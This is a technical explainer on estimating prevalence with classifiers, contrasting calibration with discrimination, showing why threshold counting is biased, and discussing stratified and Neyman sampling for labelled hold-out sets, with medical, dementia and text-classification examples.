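# Calibration for estimating prevalence: the Brier score, expected calibration error, and when calibration matters more than discrimination

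## What prevalence, calibration and discrimination mean

Prevalence is the share of a population that has some property, such as the share of adults with a disease, of comments on a website that are toxic, or of an AI system's answers that break its rules. When a population is too large for people to check every item, they often train a classifier, a program that gives each item a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to have the property. They then estimate the prevalence from those numbers. This only works if the numbers match the observed frequencies, a property statisticians call calibration. Two common measures of it are the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting and also reflects qualities other than calibration, and the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps between stated and observed frequencies.

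Calibration gets less attention than it should. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues pointed out in *Calibration* (2019) that, according to systematic reviews, medical researchers assess it far less often than discrimination, the ability to rank people with a disease above people without it. Focusing on discrimination is understandable when the aim is to decide which patient to treat, but not when it is to estimate how many people have the disease.

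### Which ones, and how many

*Text Quantification* (Sebastiani, 2014) uses two surveys to illustrate the difference between classifying individuals and estimating prevalence. A telecom company asks its customers how satisfied they are and has a classifier read the answers to identify which customers are likely to leave. A market research agency collects answers about a new advertisement to estimate the percentage of people who liked it, and doesn't need to know whether any particular respondent did. Both could use the same software, but they would need to judge its results differently.

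A classifier makes a false positive when it flags an item that lacks the property, and a false negative when it misses an item that has it. These errors cancel in a total, so a classifier that makes more mistakes can still give a more accurate count. Sebastiani compares a classifier that makes 18 false positives and 20 false negatives with another that makes 20 of each. The first is better at picking out individuals, with 38 mistakes rather than 40, but its total is two too low, while the second gets the total exactly right.

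A gap of two items hardly matters, but the gap can be large. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) gives an example with 1,000 rooftops, of which 100 have solar panels. The classifier recognises 98% of the roofs with panels and wrongly flags 3% of the bare ones. It classifies 971 roofs correctly but flags 125, which is 25% too many, because it misses only two roofs with panels and flags 27 of the 900 bare ones. Hopkins and King also warned political scientists, in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* (2010), that a method can classify a high percentage of documents correctly and still be badly biased about the proportion in each category.

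Conversely, Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, observed that even a mediocre classifier gives an accurate count if its false positives and false negatives happen to balance. This balance is unreliable because it depends on how many positives and negatives there are to misclassify, so a classifier tuned to balance its errors at one prevalence will not balance them at another.

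### The basic terms

The medical model ADNEX, which estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, can illustrate prevalence, calibration and discrimination. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) applied 32 performance measures to its results for 894 women. Of these women, 434 had a malignant tumour, so the *prevalence* in this group is 49%.

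A *score* is the number between 0 and 1 that the classifier gives an item, such as 0.30 for one particular woman. The term does not imply that the number is a trustworthy probability; that has to be checked.

A classifier turns scores into yes-or-no answers by flagging every case that scores above a *threshold*. For ADNEX, doctors often recommend a deliberately low threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a woman who has cancer.

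The *true positive rate* is the share of positives that the classifier flags. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours, or 95%. The *false positive rate* is the share of negatives that it flags, here 164 of 460 benign tumours, or 36%. Medical writers usually use the terms sensitivity, which is the true positive rate, and specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. In total, ADNEX flagged 578 women, or 65% of the group, although only 49% had cancer. This overcount is not a fault in the threshold, because doctors chose it to protect patients rather than to estimate how many had cancer.

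*Discrimination* is how well the scores separate positives from negatives, whatever their numerical values. The usual measure is the *AUC* (area under the curve). Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman with a benign one, with ties counting as half. A classifier that cannot discriminate gets 0.5, and one that separates the two groups completely gets 1. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91.

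The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this by imagining every ADNEX probability divided by 100. No woman would then come close to the 10% threshold, however obvious her cancer, but the AUC would still be 0.91.

A classifier is *calibrated* if, for every score s, a share s of the items given that score are actually positive. If ADNEX were calibrated, 30% of the women with a score of 0.30 would have a malignant tumour, as would 80% of those with a score of 0.80. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, cautions that calibration is not the same as accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives an item 0.60 and someone files it as positive, that decision has a 40% chance of being wrong.

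*Calibration-in-the-large* is a weaker property, which requires only that the average score equal the prevalence. ADNEX did not have it in this group of women. There were 23% more malignant tumours than its scores added up to, so the average score was about 39%, while the prevalence was 49%. A model with an AUC of 0.91 can therefore still give a poor estimate of prevalence. Calibration implies calibration-in-the-large, but the reverse is not true. If scores are too high for half the items and too low by the same amount for the other half, the average is right even though every score is wrong.

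Medical statisticians distinguish four levels of calibration. The lowest, "mean" calibration, is calibration-in-the-large. "Weak" calibration also requires that, on average, the scores are neither too extreme nor too close together. "Moderate" calibration is calibration as defined above. "Strong" calibration requires correct probabilities for every combination of the model's inputs, which no one achieves in practice.

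Whether a classifier's scores are calibrated depends on the population they are used on. Scores that match the frequency of disease in one hospital may not match it in another where the disease is rarer or the patients are older.

### Having one without the other

Two imaginary weather forecasters show how far calibration and discrimination can separate.

The first forecaster knows they have no skill. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, used a run of ten forecasts in which it rained on three occasions, and noted that a forecaster who can't tell one occasion from another does best to say 30% every time. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated because it rains on 30% of the occasions when the forecast is 30%. They don't discriminate at all, because every comparison between a wet and a dry occasion is a tie, which makes the AUC 0.5. They can't help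 anyone decide when to take an umbrella, but their average is exactly the share of wet occasions.

But, as Brier also saw, the forecaster does not know in advance that it will rain three times in ten and has to take that figure from past records. The average of constant forecasts is therefore whatever base rate the forecaster put in, and it will not change if the climate does. Some discrimination is therefore useful for estimating prevalence, even where calibration makes the estimate right.

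The other forecaster is very good at telling wetter days from drier ones but exaggerates the chance of rain. Suppose that out of 100 days, 50 have a 10% chance of rain and 50 have a 50% chance, so about 30 days are wet. This forecaster always knows which kind of day it is but doubles the probability, stating 20% for the drier kind and 100% for the wetter kind. Doubling keeps the days in the right order, so the AUC is about 0.74, the same as for the true probabilities, and nobody with the same information could do better. But the forecasts average 60%, so anyone who relied on them would expect about twice as many wet days as there are.

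Real models can show the same pattern. QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham both predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a study of two million patients in the United Kingdom, their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 and 0.776 respectively, but QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20% risk, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

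### Where the ideas come from

The subject has grown up in at least three places, largely without contact between them, and the vocabulary still suffers from it.

Meteorologists were the first to ask how good stated probabilities are. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a way to score forecasts that forecasters could not game, for example by stating probabilities they did not believe. Attaching numbers to forecasts was already an old practice, and Brier cites an article from 1906. The 1950 paper also compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies for a series of 85 rain forecasts. The two were related, but Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale, because the forecasts were better at ranking the chance of rain than at giving its actual probability. Brier added that a good match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies does not by itself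 make forecasts useful, since usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1.

Epidemiologists started with prevalence. Their screening tests gave a positive or negative result that was sometimes wrong. According to Feinstein's *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests* (1975), Yerushalmy introduced the terms sensitivity and specificity in 1947. The earliest method Sebastiani found for estimating prevalence from an imperfect test is Gart and Buck's, from 1966. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of the share of sick people and gave the necessary adjustment, which epidemiologists now call the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Epidemiologists had an advantage over later users of classifiers, because the sensitivity and specificity of a screening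 test are typically known and fairly constant, while those of a classifier usually are not.

Machine learning researchers at first estimated prevalence only to improve classification. In 2005, Forman, at Hewlett-Packard Labs, made it the goal and called the task *quantification*. Forman's examples were the number of news articles about terrorism each month and the volume of a competitor's advertising, where only the count matters. *A Review on Quantification Learning* (González, Castaño and colleagues, 2016) credits Forman with the first formal definition of the task in machine learning, which is to learn from labelled examples and then give the best estimate of how the classes are distributed in an unlabelled set. Quantification is easily confused with "uncertainty quantification", a different subject that often appears alongside the word "calibration". Statisticians and epidemiologists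 call much the same task "prevalence estimation", and some machine learning papers call it "class prior estimation".

Forman also considered adding up a classifier's probabilities but called the idea "ill-conceived", arguing that calibrated probabilities stop being calibrated as soon as the prevalence changes. This objection is serious when the prevalence may have changed since someone last checked the scores, but much weaker when the labels used for checking come from the same population whose prevalence is being estimated.

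### A population of 10,000 items

The calculations from here on use a single invented population of 10,000 items, which can be patients, comments or anything else. The items fall into three groups.

| Group | Items | True rate of positives | Positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 8,000 | 2% | 160 |
| Middle | 1,500 | 20% | 300 |
| High | 500 | 80% | 400 |
| All | 10,000 | 8.6% | 860 |

The prevalence is 8.6%. In practice nobody would know this figure, but the example states it so that readers can compare each estimate with it.

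The classifier can tell the groups apart but not the items within a group. For example, it cannot distinguish the 100 negatives in the high group from the 400 positives. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) notes that items with identical features but contradictory labels are more common in quantification than in ordinary classification, so this example is less artificial than it may seem.

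The high group is the best place to look for positives, since four in five of its items are positive. But more than half of all positives, 460 of 860, are in other groups. The low group alone has 160, mixed in with 7,840 negatives. An estimate of prevalence has to include these, even though no one could say which items they are.

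## Why a prevalence estimate depends on calibration and not on ranking

Averaging the scores accounts for positives that cannot be identified individually. If the classifier gives every item in the low group a score of 0.02, those 8,000 items add 8,000 × 0.02 = 160 to the sum of the scores. This equals the number of positives among them, although no single item looks likely to be positive. The middle group adds 1,500 × 0.20 = 300 and the high group adds 500 × 0.80 = 400. The sum is 860, and dividing it by 10,000 gives the true prevalence, 8.6%.

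### The average of calibrated scores is the prevalence

This works for any calibrated scores, as Moreo proves in three steps. Suppose a population has N items, n(s) of them have the score s, and p(s) of those are positive.

1. Group the items by score. The sum of all the scores is then the sum of s × n(s) over the different values of s.
2. Substitute the definition of calibration, which is that s = p(s) / n(s). Each term s × n(s) becomes p(s), the number of positives with that score.
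3. Add up the terms. Every positive item has exactly one score, so the p(s) add up to the total number of positives. Dividing by N gives the prevalence.

The proof holds whether a classifier separates positives from negatives almost completely or gives every item the same score, because it doesn't use the order of the scores or the distance between the scores of positives and negatives.

Many classifiers give nearly every item a different score. A group of one item is either 0% or 100% positive, so its share of positives can't match a score of 0.30. Calibration then has to refer to the large population from which the items come. If the classifier is calibrated, 30% of all the items in that population that would score 0.30 are positive. The average score over the population still equals its prevalence, and the average score over a random sample differs from the sample's own prevalence only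 by chance.

Moreo also proves the converse, that a perfect prevalence estimator would yield a perfect calibrator. The calibrator would group items by the raw score the classifier gave them, apply the estimator to each group, and use the estimated prevalence as that group's new score. With raw scores of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.95 for the three groups, the estimates would be 2%, 20% and 80%, which are the calibrated scores. If two groups get the same estimate, they merge into one, but the merged group has the same prevalence as its parts, so the new scores are still calibrated. Moreo extends the equivalence to predicting a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data, so a perfect solution to any one of the three tasks would solve the other two.

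The converse requires an estimator that is right for every set of items that share a score. Being right about one whole population is much easier. The error of the average score is

average score − prevalence = sum over s of (n(s) / N) × (s − p(s) / n(s)),

which is the average gap between score and observed share, with its sign. Positive and negative gaps can cancel. If the classifier gave the three groups scores of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.96, the sum would be 80 + 300 + 480, which is again 860. The estimate for the low group is half what it should be and the one for the high group is 20% too high, but the total is exactly right. For one fixed population, calibration-in-the-large is therefore enough.

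### The same ranking with different estimates

Now suppose the classifier gives the three groups scores of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.95. The groups stay in the same order, so the AUC is 0.864 with either set of scores. There are 860 × 9,140 = 7,860,400 ways to pair a positive item with a negative one. The positive item is in the higher group in 5,968,000 of these pairs, and both items are in the same group in another 1,654,400, which each count as half. But the average score rises from 8.6% to 20.25%.

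| Scores for the low, middle and high groups | AUC | Average score | Share scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.02, 0.20, 0.80 | 0.864 | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| 0.10, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.864 | 20.25% | 5.0% |
| 0.086 for every item | 0.5 | 8.6% | 0% |

Scores with the same ranking could have almost any average. Scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 average 0.2%, while 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 average 98%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains that the AUC measures how an ideally calibrated version of the scores would perform, not how the actual scores do.

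Sanjay Kaul described a case similar to NICE Framingham in *What property is important in a risk prediction model?* (2014), on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. The heart-risk calculator released with the 2013 American cholesterol guidelines had an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8, which is fair for such models, but it overestimated risk by 75% to 150% in recent groups of patients. Its developers had used data from the 1990s, and many of the recent patients were taking statins, which change the risk.

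The constant score in the last row of the table, like the unskilled forecaster's 30%, is right only if someone already knows the prevalence. A classifier that discriminates well can reduce the number of labels needed and give some protection when the population changes.

### Why counting is biased

The simplest way to estimate prevalence is to count the items that score above a threshold, often 0.5. With the calibrated scores, this counts only the 500 items in the high group and gives an estimate of 5.0% instead of 8.6%.

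The scores are perfectly calibrated, and no other threshold would classify more items correctly than 0.5. That threshold produces 560 mistakes, while a lower one that also flagged the middle group would produce 1,460. The count of flagged items is still 360 too low, because 460 of the 560 mistakes are positives missed in the low and middle groups and only 100 are negatives flagged in the high group.

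Wu and Resnick point out in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) that counting the items above a threshold treats every score above it as a probability of 1 and every score below it as 0. In the example, rounding 0.80 up to 1 overcounts positives by 100, and rounding 0.20 and 0.02 down to 0 misses 460. Moving the threshold doesn't fix this, because the only possible estimates are 0%, 5%, 20% and 100%.

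More generally, the share of items that a classifier flags is, on average,

prevalence × true positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate.

The first term is the positives it finds and the second is the negatives it flags by mistake. The total equals the prevalence only if the false positives exactly replace the missed positives. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* shows that, for fixed error rates, this happens at a single prevalence:

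false positive rate / (false positive rate + 1 − true positive rate).

In the three-group example, the true positive rate is 400 / 860, or 46.5%, and the false positive rate is 100 / 9,140, or 1.1%. A classifier with those rates would give the correct count of positives only if the prevalence were 2.0%. The solar panel classifier from the previous section, with rates of 98% and 3%, would do so only if 60% of roofs had panels.

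When a property is rare, even tiny error rates can badly distort the count. *A Bayesian Approach to Latent Class Modeling* discusses estimates of the prevalence of schizophrenia in Quebec, which ranged from 0.59% to 1.46% and were calculated as if the method for finding cases in health records had no errors. If the method's sensitivity and specificity were both 99.5%, a count of 1% would mean a true prevalence of only 0.5%. Out of 10,000 people, about 50 would have schizophrenia and the method would find nearly all of them, but it would also flag about 50 of the 9,950 who don't have it.

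A reviewer can find the direction of the bias from two commonly reported figures, sensitivity and positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged items that are really positive. Hamm, Marrie and colleagues (2026), in *Misclassification bias in chronic disease case ascertainment algorithms*, give the rule that counting flagged items overestimates prevalence when sensitivity is higher than positive predictive value, and underestimates it when sensitivity is lower. The rule holds because sensitivity divided by positive predictive value equals the number flagged divided by the number of actual positives. In the three-group example, this ratio is 46.5% / 80% = 0.58, so counting gives 0.58 times the true prevalence of 8.6%, or 5.0%.

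Hamm and colleagues tested algorithms for identifying chronic diseases from health records in the Canadian province of Manitoba. For multiple sclerosis, sensitivity ranged from 62% to 85% across versions of the algorithm and positive predictive value from 21% to 60%. Because the lowest sensitivity exceeded the highest positive predictive value, every version must have overcounted cases, even though specificity was at least 98%. For diabetes in people aged 18 and under, the ranges were 87% to 95% and 92% to 95%, so a simple count would have been close. Multiple sclerosis affected 1.0% of its test group and diabetes affected 5.7% of its own, so multiple sclerosis had fewer true cases to outweigh the false ones.

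People who choose a threshold to improve classification can also change the count without noticing. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, used a classifier to detect 19 values, such as security and achievement, in news articles and party manifestos, and compared its counts with expert labels for 14,569 sentences. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier found 39% too few mentions of values. Researchers in this field usually choose the threshold that maximises F1, a measure that balances missed positives against false ones, and at that threshold it found 28% too many. F1 does not count items correctly left unflagged, so a threshold that flags generously scores better when a property is rare.

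Yeste and Rosso got the total within 1% by choosing a threshold for each value that flagged as many sentences as the experts had in a separate labelled sample. False positives and false negatives then balance by design, but only for texts that resemble that sample. Averaging the classifier's probabilities gave a total that was 14% too high before a simple recalibration on the same sample, and exactly right afterward. Card and Smith (2018) had already argued for emphasizing calibration when the labels are human judgements of a text, in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*.

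The original probabilities had an expected calibration error of only 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points, but the relative error was 14% because each value appears in only about 3% of sentences on average. At that prevalence, an average that is 0.4 percentage points too high is 14% too high.

### Estimating dementia in 41 million people

Health researchers have used predicted probabilities to estimate prevalence on a very large scale. *Expected and diagnosed rates of mild cognitive impairment and dementia* (Mattke, Jun and colleagues, 2023) estimated how many older Americans have dementia or mild cognitive impairment, a less severe decline that can precede dementia. Medical records alone were not enough, because doctors often miss these conditions and the study aimed to measure how often.

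The researchers fitted models to data from 2000 to 2014 from the Health and Retirement Study, a representative survey of older Americans that includes cognitive tests. The models predict the probability of dementia and of mild cognitive impairment from sex, age, race and ethnicity, the year, and whether the person also has Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The researchers checked the models on the 2016 survey. The models predicted that 8.2% of respondents aged 65 and over would have dementia, compared with 7.8% based on the tests. For mild cognitive impairment, the figures were 17.6% and 17.5%.

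The models were much worse at discrimination, which is not surprising given how little information they used about each person. The AUC was 0.772 for dementia and only 0.670 for mild cognitive impairment, but the estimated total was more accurate for mild cognitive impairment.

Mattke and colleagues then applied the models to 41.2 million people in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. They estimated that 8.6% had dementia, coincidentally the same prevalence as in the three-group example, and that 19.6%, or about 8 million people, had mild cognitive impairment. Only 1.5% had a recorded diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment, so about 7.4 million cases were undiagnosed.

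The check on the 2016 survey is good evidence of calibration-in-the-large among people like the survey's respondents, judged by the survey's own tests, but it can't show that those tests agree with a doctor's diagnosis. For mild cognitive impairment, the estimate of 8.06 million is close to the 7.95 million implied by an earlier meta-analysis. For dementia, two other studies of Americans aged 65 and over found higher rates, 10.0% and 11.3%, and Mattke and colleagues accept that their own figure may be too low. Hudomiet, Hurd and Rohwedder, in *Trends in inequalities in the prevalence of dementia in the United States* (2022), estimated 8.5% for 2016 with a more elaborate model. Their estimate is very close to Mattke and colleagues' figure but doesn't independently confirm it, because both used the same survey.

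### A correct total can hide wrong subgroups

Mattke and colleagues also estimated that 17.5% of Black people, 14.8% of Hispanic people and 6.8% of non-Hispanic White people in Medicare have dementia. Comparing these figures with recorded diagnoses suggests that doctors miss about 30% of dementia cases among Black people and diagnose 37% too many among White people. This conclusion requires the average score to be right in each group, not just overall, and the researchers warn that their way of classifying the survey's test results may overestimate dementia in minority groups.

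Another model built on the same survey shows that the worry is realistic. Hurd and colleagues used it in *Monetary costs of dementia in the United States* (2013) to estimate that 14.7% of Americans over 70 had dementia. In *Improving accuracy in the estimation of probable dementia*, Kim, Glymour and colleagues (2025) compared the model's predictions with much more thorough cognitive assessments. Among people who answered the survey themselves, the AUC was 0.87 for White, 0.86 for Hispanic and 0.81 for Black participants. The calibration intercept, which should be 0 and is generally negative when predictions are too high, was −0.15 for White participants but −1.15 for Hispanic and −1.23 for Black participants. The model ranked Hispanic participants almost as well as White ones, but its probabilities for them were much less well calibrated.

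This can happen even when scores are perfectly calibrated for the population as a whole. Suppose the 1,500 items in the middle group are split evenly between two regions, with 30% positive in one and 10% in the other. A score of 0.20 is calibrated for the whole group, and the classifier may lack the information to do better. But averaging the scores within each region gives an estimate of 150 positives in both, when there are 225 in one and 75 in the other, so the estimates miss the difference between the regions.

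Yeste and Rosso found the same pattern in real texts. Their recalibrated averages were exactly right overall, but the estimated differences between manifestos and news were only about two thirds of their true size, and those between the languages the texts were written in were little more than a third. They fitted one correction for all the sentences, about 90% of which came from news.

Counting flagged sentences can also shrink the differences between sources. In an example from the same paper, a value appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences, and a classifier finds half of the positives and flags 5% of the negatives in both. It therefore flags 11.3% of manifesto sentences and 7.7% of news sentences. The average of these two estimates is 9.5%, close to the true 10%, but the estimated difference is only 3.6 percentage points, compared with a true difference of 8.

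The problem also affects anyone who uses one set of calibrated scores to estimate many different prevalences. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a system that estimates how many records meet a given criterion. Across 1.66 million combinations of record and criterion, the sum of its initial probabilities was nearly correct, at 1.01 times the number of matches. But the ratio was 2.26 for criteria that fewer than 1% of records met, and 0.90 for criteria that more than 20% met.

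Separate estimates for each region, language or ethnic group therefore require calibration-in-the-large within each group, checked with labels from that group. The labelled samples need not be very large. When Yeste and Rosso used about 58 labelled documents per language to correct each language separately, the average error in a language's total was about 4%, compared with 16.5% when they counted using thresholds matched to the whole sample.

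### Uses that need ranking

Ranking matters when someone has to decide which items to deal with first, such as a hospital deciding which patients to see or a moderator working through a queue of reported comments. Suppose a team has time to check 500 of the 10,000 items. If it checks those with the highest scores, it will find 400 positives, whether the scores are 0.02, 0.20 and 0.80 or the inflated 0.10, 0.50 and 0.95. With a constant score of 0.086, it can only pick at random and will find about 43.

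Case finding, the search for people who have a disease but no diagnosis, also depends on discrimination. Mattke and colleagues' model could estimate that 7.4 million people had undiagnosed mild cognitive impairment, but it would be poor at identifying them. The predicted rate was highest among people aged 85 and over, but even in that group it was only 31.5%. If a clinic invited all of them for assessment, more than two thirds would not have the condition.

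Ranking alone is not enough if the decision depends on a fixed level of risk instead of a fixed number of places. A rule to investigate everything with more than a 5% chance of being positive selects 2,000 items using the calibrated scores and all 10,000 using the inflated ones. But Flores and colleagues point out that such a rule only needs the scores to show correctly whether each item's chance is above or below 5%. The rule would select the correct 2,000 items with scores of 0.01, 0.50 and 0.95, but the average of those scores would still put the prevalence at 13%.

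## Drawing a labelled hold-out sample and plotting the calibration curve

Checking whether a classifier's scores are calibrated requires comparing them with correct answers. These come from a hold-out sample, a set of items that people have labelled positive or negative and that were not used to train the classifier.

### Defining the population and a positive

Before labelling begins, researchers need to decide which items make up the population and what counts as a positive. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick estimated how many comments on news stories were toxic on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube. They included only stories with at least ten comments on each platform, and took the same number of comments per story from each. Otherwise, a controversial story that drew most of its comments on one platform could have made that platform look more toxic.

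Their classifier was the Perspective API, a widely used tool that scores comments for toxicity. They gave labellers the same definition its developers had used, which covers comments rude or unreasonable enough to drive readers away. A stricter definition would have lowered the prevalence, and scores calibrated for one definition are generally not calibrated for another. Calibration also depends on the classifier's version. In May 2022, the Perspective API started giving many comments much lower scores, so a calibration curve for the old version did not fit the new one.

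### Choosing which items to label

The simplest design is a random sample, in which every item in the population has the same chance of selection. The share of positives in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the prevalence, but using the classifier's scores can make the estimate more precise.

To do this, researchers divide the population into groups by score, draw items at random within each group, and weight the results by the size of the groups:

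estimate = sum over groups of (group's share of the population) × (share of positives among its labelled items).

The estimate is unbiased even if the scores are badly calibrated, because the scores only affect which items people label.

Suppose there is money for 1,000 labels in the three-group example. *Proportional* allocation takes 800 from the low group, 150 from the middle group and 50 from the high group. A simple random sample contains the same numbers on average, but it might include 60 items from the high group, which would add seven or eight positives by luck. Fixing the number taken from each group removes this source of error.

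*Neyman allocation*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, takes more labels from groups whose outcomes vary more. Each group's share of the labels is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes (*TS-Neyman*, 2026). For yes-or-no labels, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's rate of positives. The standard deviation is 0.14 in the low group and 0.40 in the other two. Multiplying by the group sizes gives 1,120, 600 and 200, so the low group gets 1,120 / 1,920 of the labels, or 583.

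| Design | Labels in the low, middle and high groups | Positives expected among the labels | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple random | about 800, 150, 50 | 86 | 0.84 points |
| Proportional | 800, 150, 50 | 86 | 0.66 points |
| Equal numbers | 333, 333, 334 | 340 | 0.67 points |
| Neyman | 583, 313, 104 | 157 | 0.57 points |

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance, here in percentage points of prevalence. Neyman allocation reduces it by about a third compared with a simple random sample. Equal allocation estimates prevalence no more precisely than proportional allocation, but it shows much more clearly what happens at high scores, where there are few items.

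Weighting is essential whenever the groups are not sampled in proportion to their size. With equal numbers from each group, 34% of the labelled items are positive, about four times the true prevalence. The weighted estimate is 0.80 × 2% + 0.15 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 8.6%. The classifier's error rates also need weighting, as Wu and Resnick warn. At a threshold of 0.5, the equal sample without weights would give a true positive rate of 78% and a false positive rate of 10%, when the real figures are 47% and 1%. The sampling does not distort the share of positives at a given score, because selection depends only on the score.

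Neyman allocation requires the rate of positives in each group, which nobody knows yet. One solution is to treat the scores as correct and calculate the standard deviations from them. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on data for which people had already labelled every item. They hid the labels, revealed only those that a given design would have selected, and compared the resulting estimates with the truth. Part of the data consisted of 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems. The aim was to estimate the share of answers that the cited evidence supported, using 250 labels per system.

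Proportional allocation across ten score groups worked well. For one system, the mean squared error of a simple random sample was almost three times as high. Using the scores to allocate labels unequally reduced the error further for 13 of the 19 systems, by half in one case, but raised it by 72% for another. That system had a group of answers with scores very close to 1, which implied that nearly all were positive, so the formula gave the group five labels instead of 25. Only 77% were positive. When Liu and colleagues made the scores artificially more extreme, the error rose in 26 of 27 tests. Unequal allocation therefore depends on the scores being well calibrated, which is what the sample is supposed to check.

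Another solution is to estimate the standard deviations from a small labelled pilot sample, but *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation* (2025) cautions that early estimates are volatile and can reduce a group's next batch to zero. In the three-group example, 20 pilot labels from the low group have a 67% chance of containing no positives. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the group would get no more labels even though it contains 160 positives.

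Pilot labels can also bias the final estimate. If a pilot happens to find no positives in a group, the group gets few further labels and its estimate stays near zero. If the pilot finds too many positives, the group gets more labels, which correct the mistake. In Liu and colleagues' tests, 95% confidence intervals based on pooled labels from a pilot and a second round contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time.

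They recommend starting with proportional allocation. It needs no pilot and no assumptions about the scores, and in the three-group example it gives more than half of Neyman allocation's reduction in standard error. The number of groups should suit the number of labels. In one of their datasets, dividing 100 labels among 40 groups left 30 groups with two labels each, and halving the number of score ranges reduced the error.

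### How many labels are enough

The number of positives matters more than the number of labels. If the prevalence is 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 items contains one positive on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

A useful target for planning is the *observed-to-expected ratio*, which is the number of positives in the sample divided by the sum of its scores. A ratio of 1 means that the average score equals the share of positives. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, give a formula for its precision:

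standard error of log(observed / expected) = √((1 − prevalence) / (number of labels × prevalence)).

With 1,000 random labels and a prevalence of 8.6%, the standard error is 0.10, so a ratio of exactly 1 would have a 95% interval from 0.82 to 1.22. Narrowing the interval to about 10% either side would take about 4,500 labels, or about 420,000 at a prevalence of 0.1%. Both samples would contain roughly 400 positives.

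Medical statisticians often use rules of thumb instead. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 positives and ideally 200 or more. Van Calster and colleagues mention a minimum of 200 positives and 200 negatives for a precise calibration curve. Finding 200 positives by random sampling would take about 2,300 labels in the three-group example and 200,000 at a prevalence of 0.1%. However, Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found that simulating the planned study gives more reliable sample sizes than rules of thumb.

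Sampling more heavily at high scores finds positives with fewer labels, but it is not safe to leave out low scores altogether. In the three-group example, a team that labelled only the middle and high groups would have no information about the 160 positives in the low group, out of 860 in total.

### When labellers miss positives

This assumes the labels are correct. People looking for something rare tend to miss it. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect* and have documented it among radiologists and airport baggage screeners.

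Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied the effect using images of white blood cells, some of them cancerous "blast" cells. In a laboratory experiment, students missed 51.1% of the blasts when only 10% of images showed one, even though the experimenters had told them the proportion.

Taking a majority vote among several people usually helps, but in this case it made things worse. If three people each have a 40% chance of recognising a positive, and their errors are independent, the majority will recognise it only 35% of the time. With more people, the majority is even more likely to miss it.

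Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Participants got feedback on the third of the images that had known answers. The researchers measured performance on the other two thirds, of which 20% were blasts. They set the share of blasts among the feedback images to either 20% or 50%, and asked some participants for a yes-or-no answer and others for a probability.

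When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, groups of nine people giving yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the blasts. Raising the share of blasts in the feedback to 50% reduced the misses but increased false alarms. Asking for probabilities and averaging them also reduced the misses. With 20% feedback, the best method was to recalibrate the probabilities against the known answers, first for each participant and then for the group average. The groups then missed about 9% of blasts, with about 3% false alarms.

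These differences have a large effect on the prevalence estimate. The groups giving yes-or-no answers found 72% of the blasts and had a false alarm rate below 3%, so they would have estimated a prevalence between 14% and 17% instead of 20%. Recalibrated probabilities would have given an estimate of about 21%.

Label errors also make calibrated scores look miscalibrated. If labellers in the three-group example missed 28% of positives and made no other mistakes, the labelled prevalence would be 6.2%, and perfectly calibrated scores would seem 39% too high. Comparing the scores with the labels can't show which are wrong. Someone has to check a random sample of the labels more carefully, including the negative ones.

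Labellers' false positives inflate estimates of a low prevalence, just as a classifier's do. If the prevalence is 0.1% and labellers wrongly flag 1% of negatives, they produce about ten false positives for every real positive.

Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of images with known answers. The set for giving feedback can contain as many positives as it takes to keep labellers alert, but the set for measuring performance should have the same prevalence as the real data.

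### When labellers disagree

Labellers can disagree without any of them making a mistake. Whether a comment is toxic, for example, depends partly on who reads it, so the definition of a positive has to specify whose judgement counts and how to combine several judgements.

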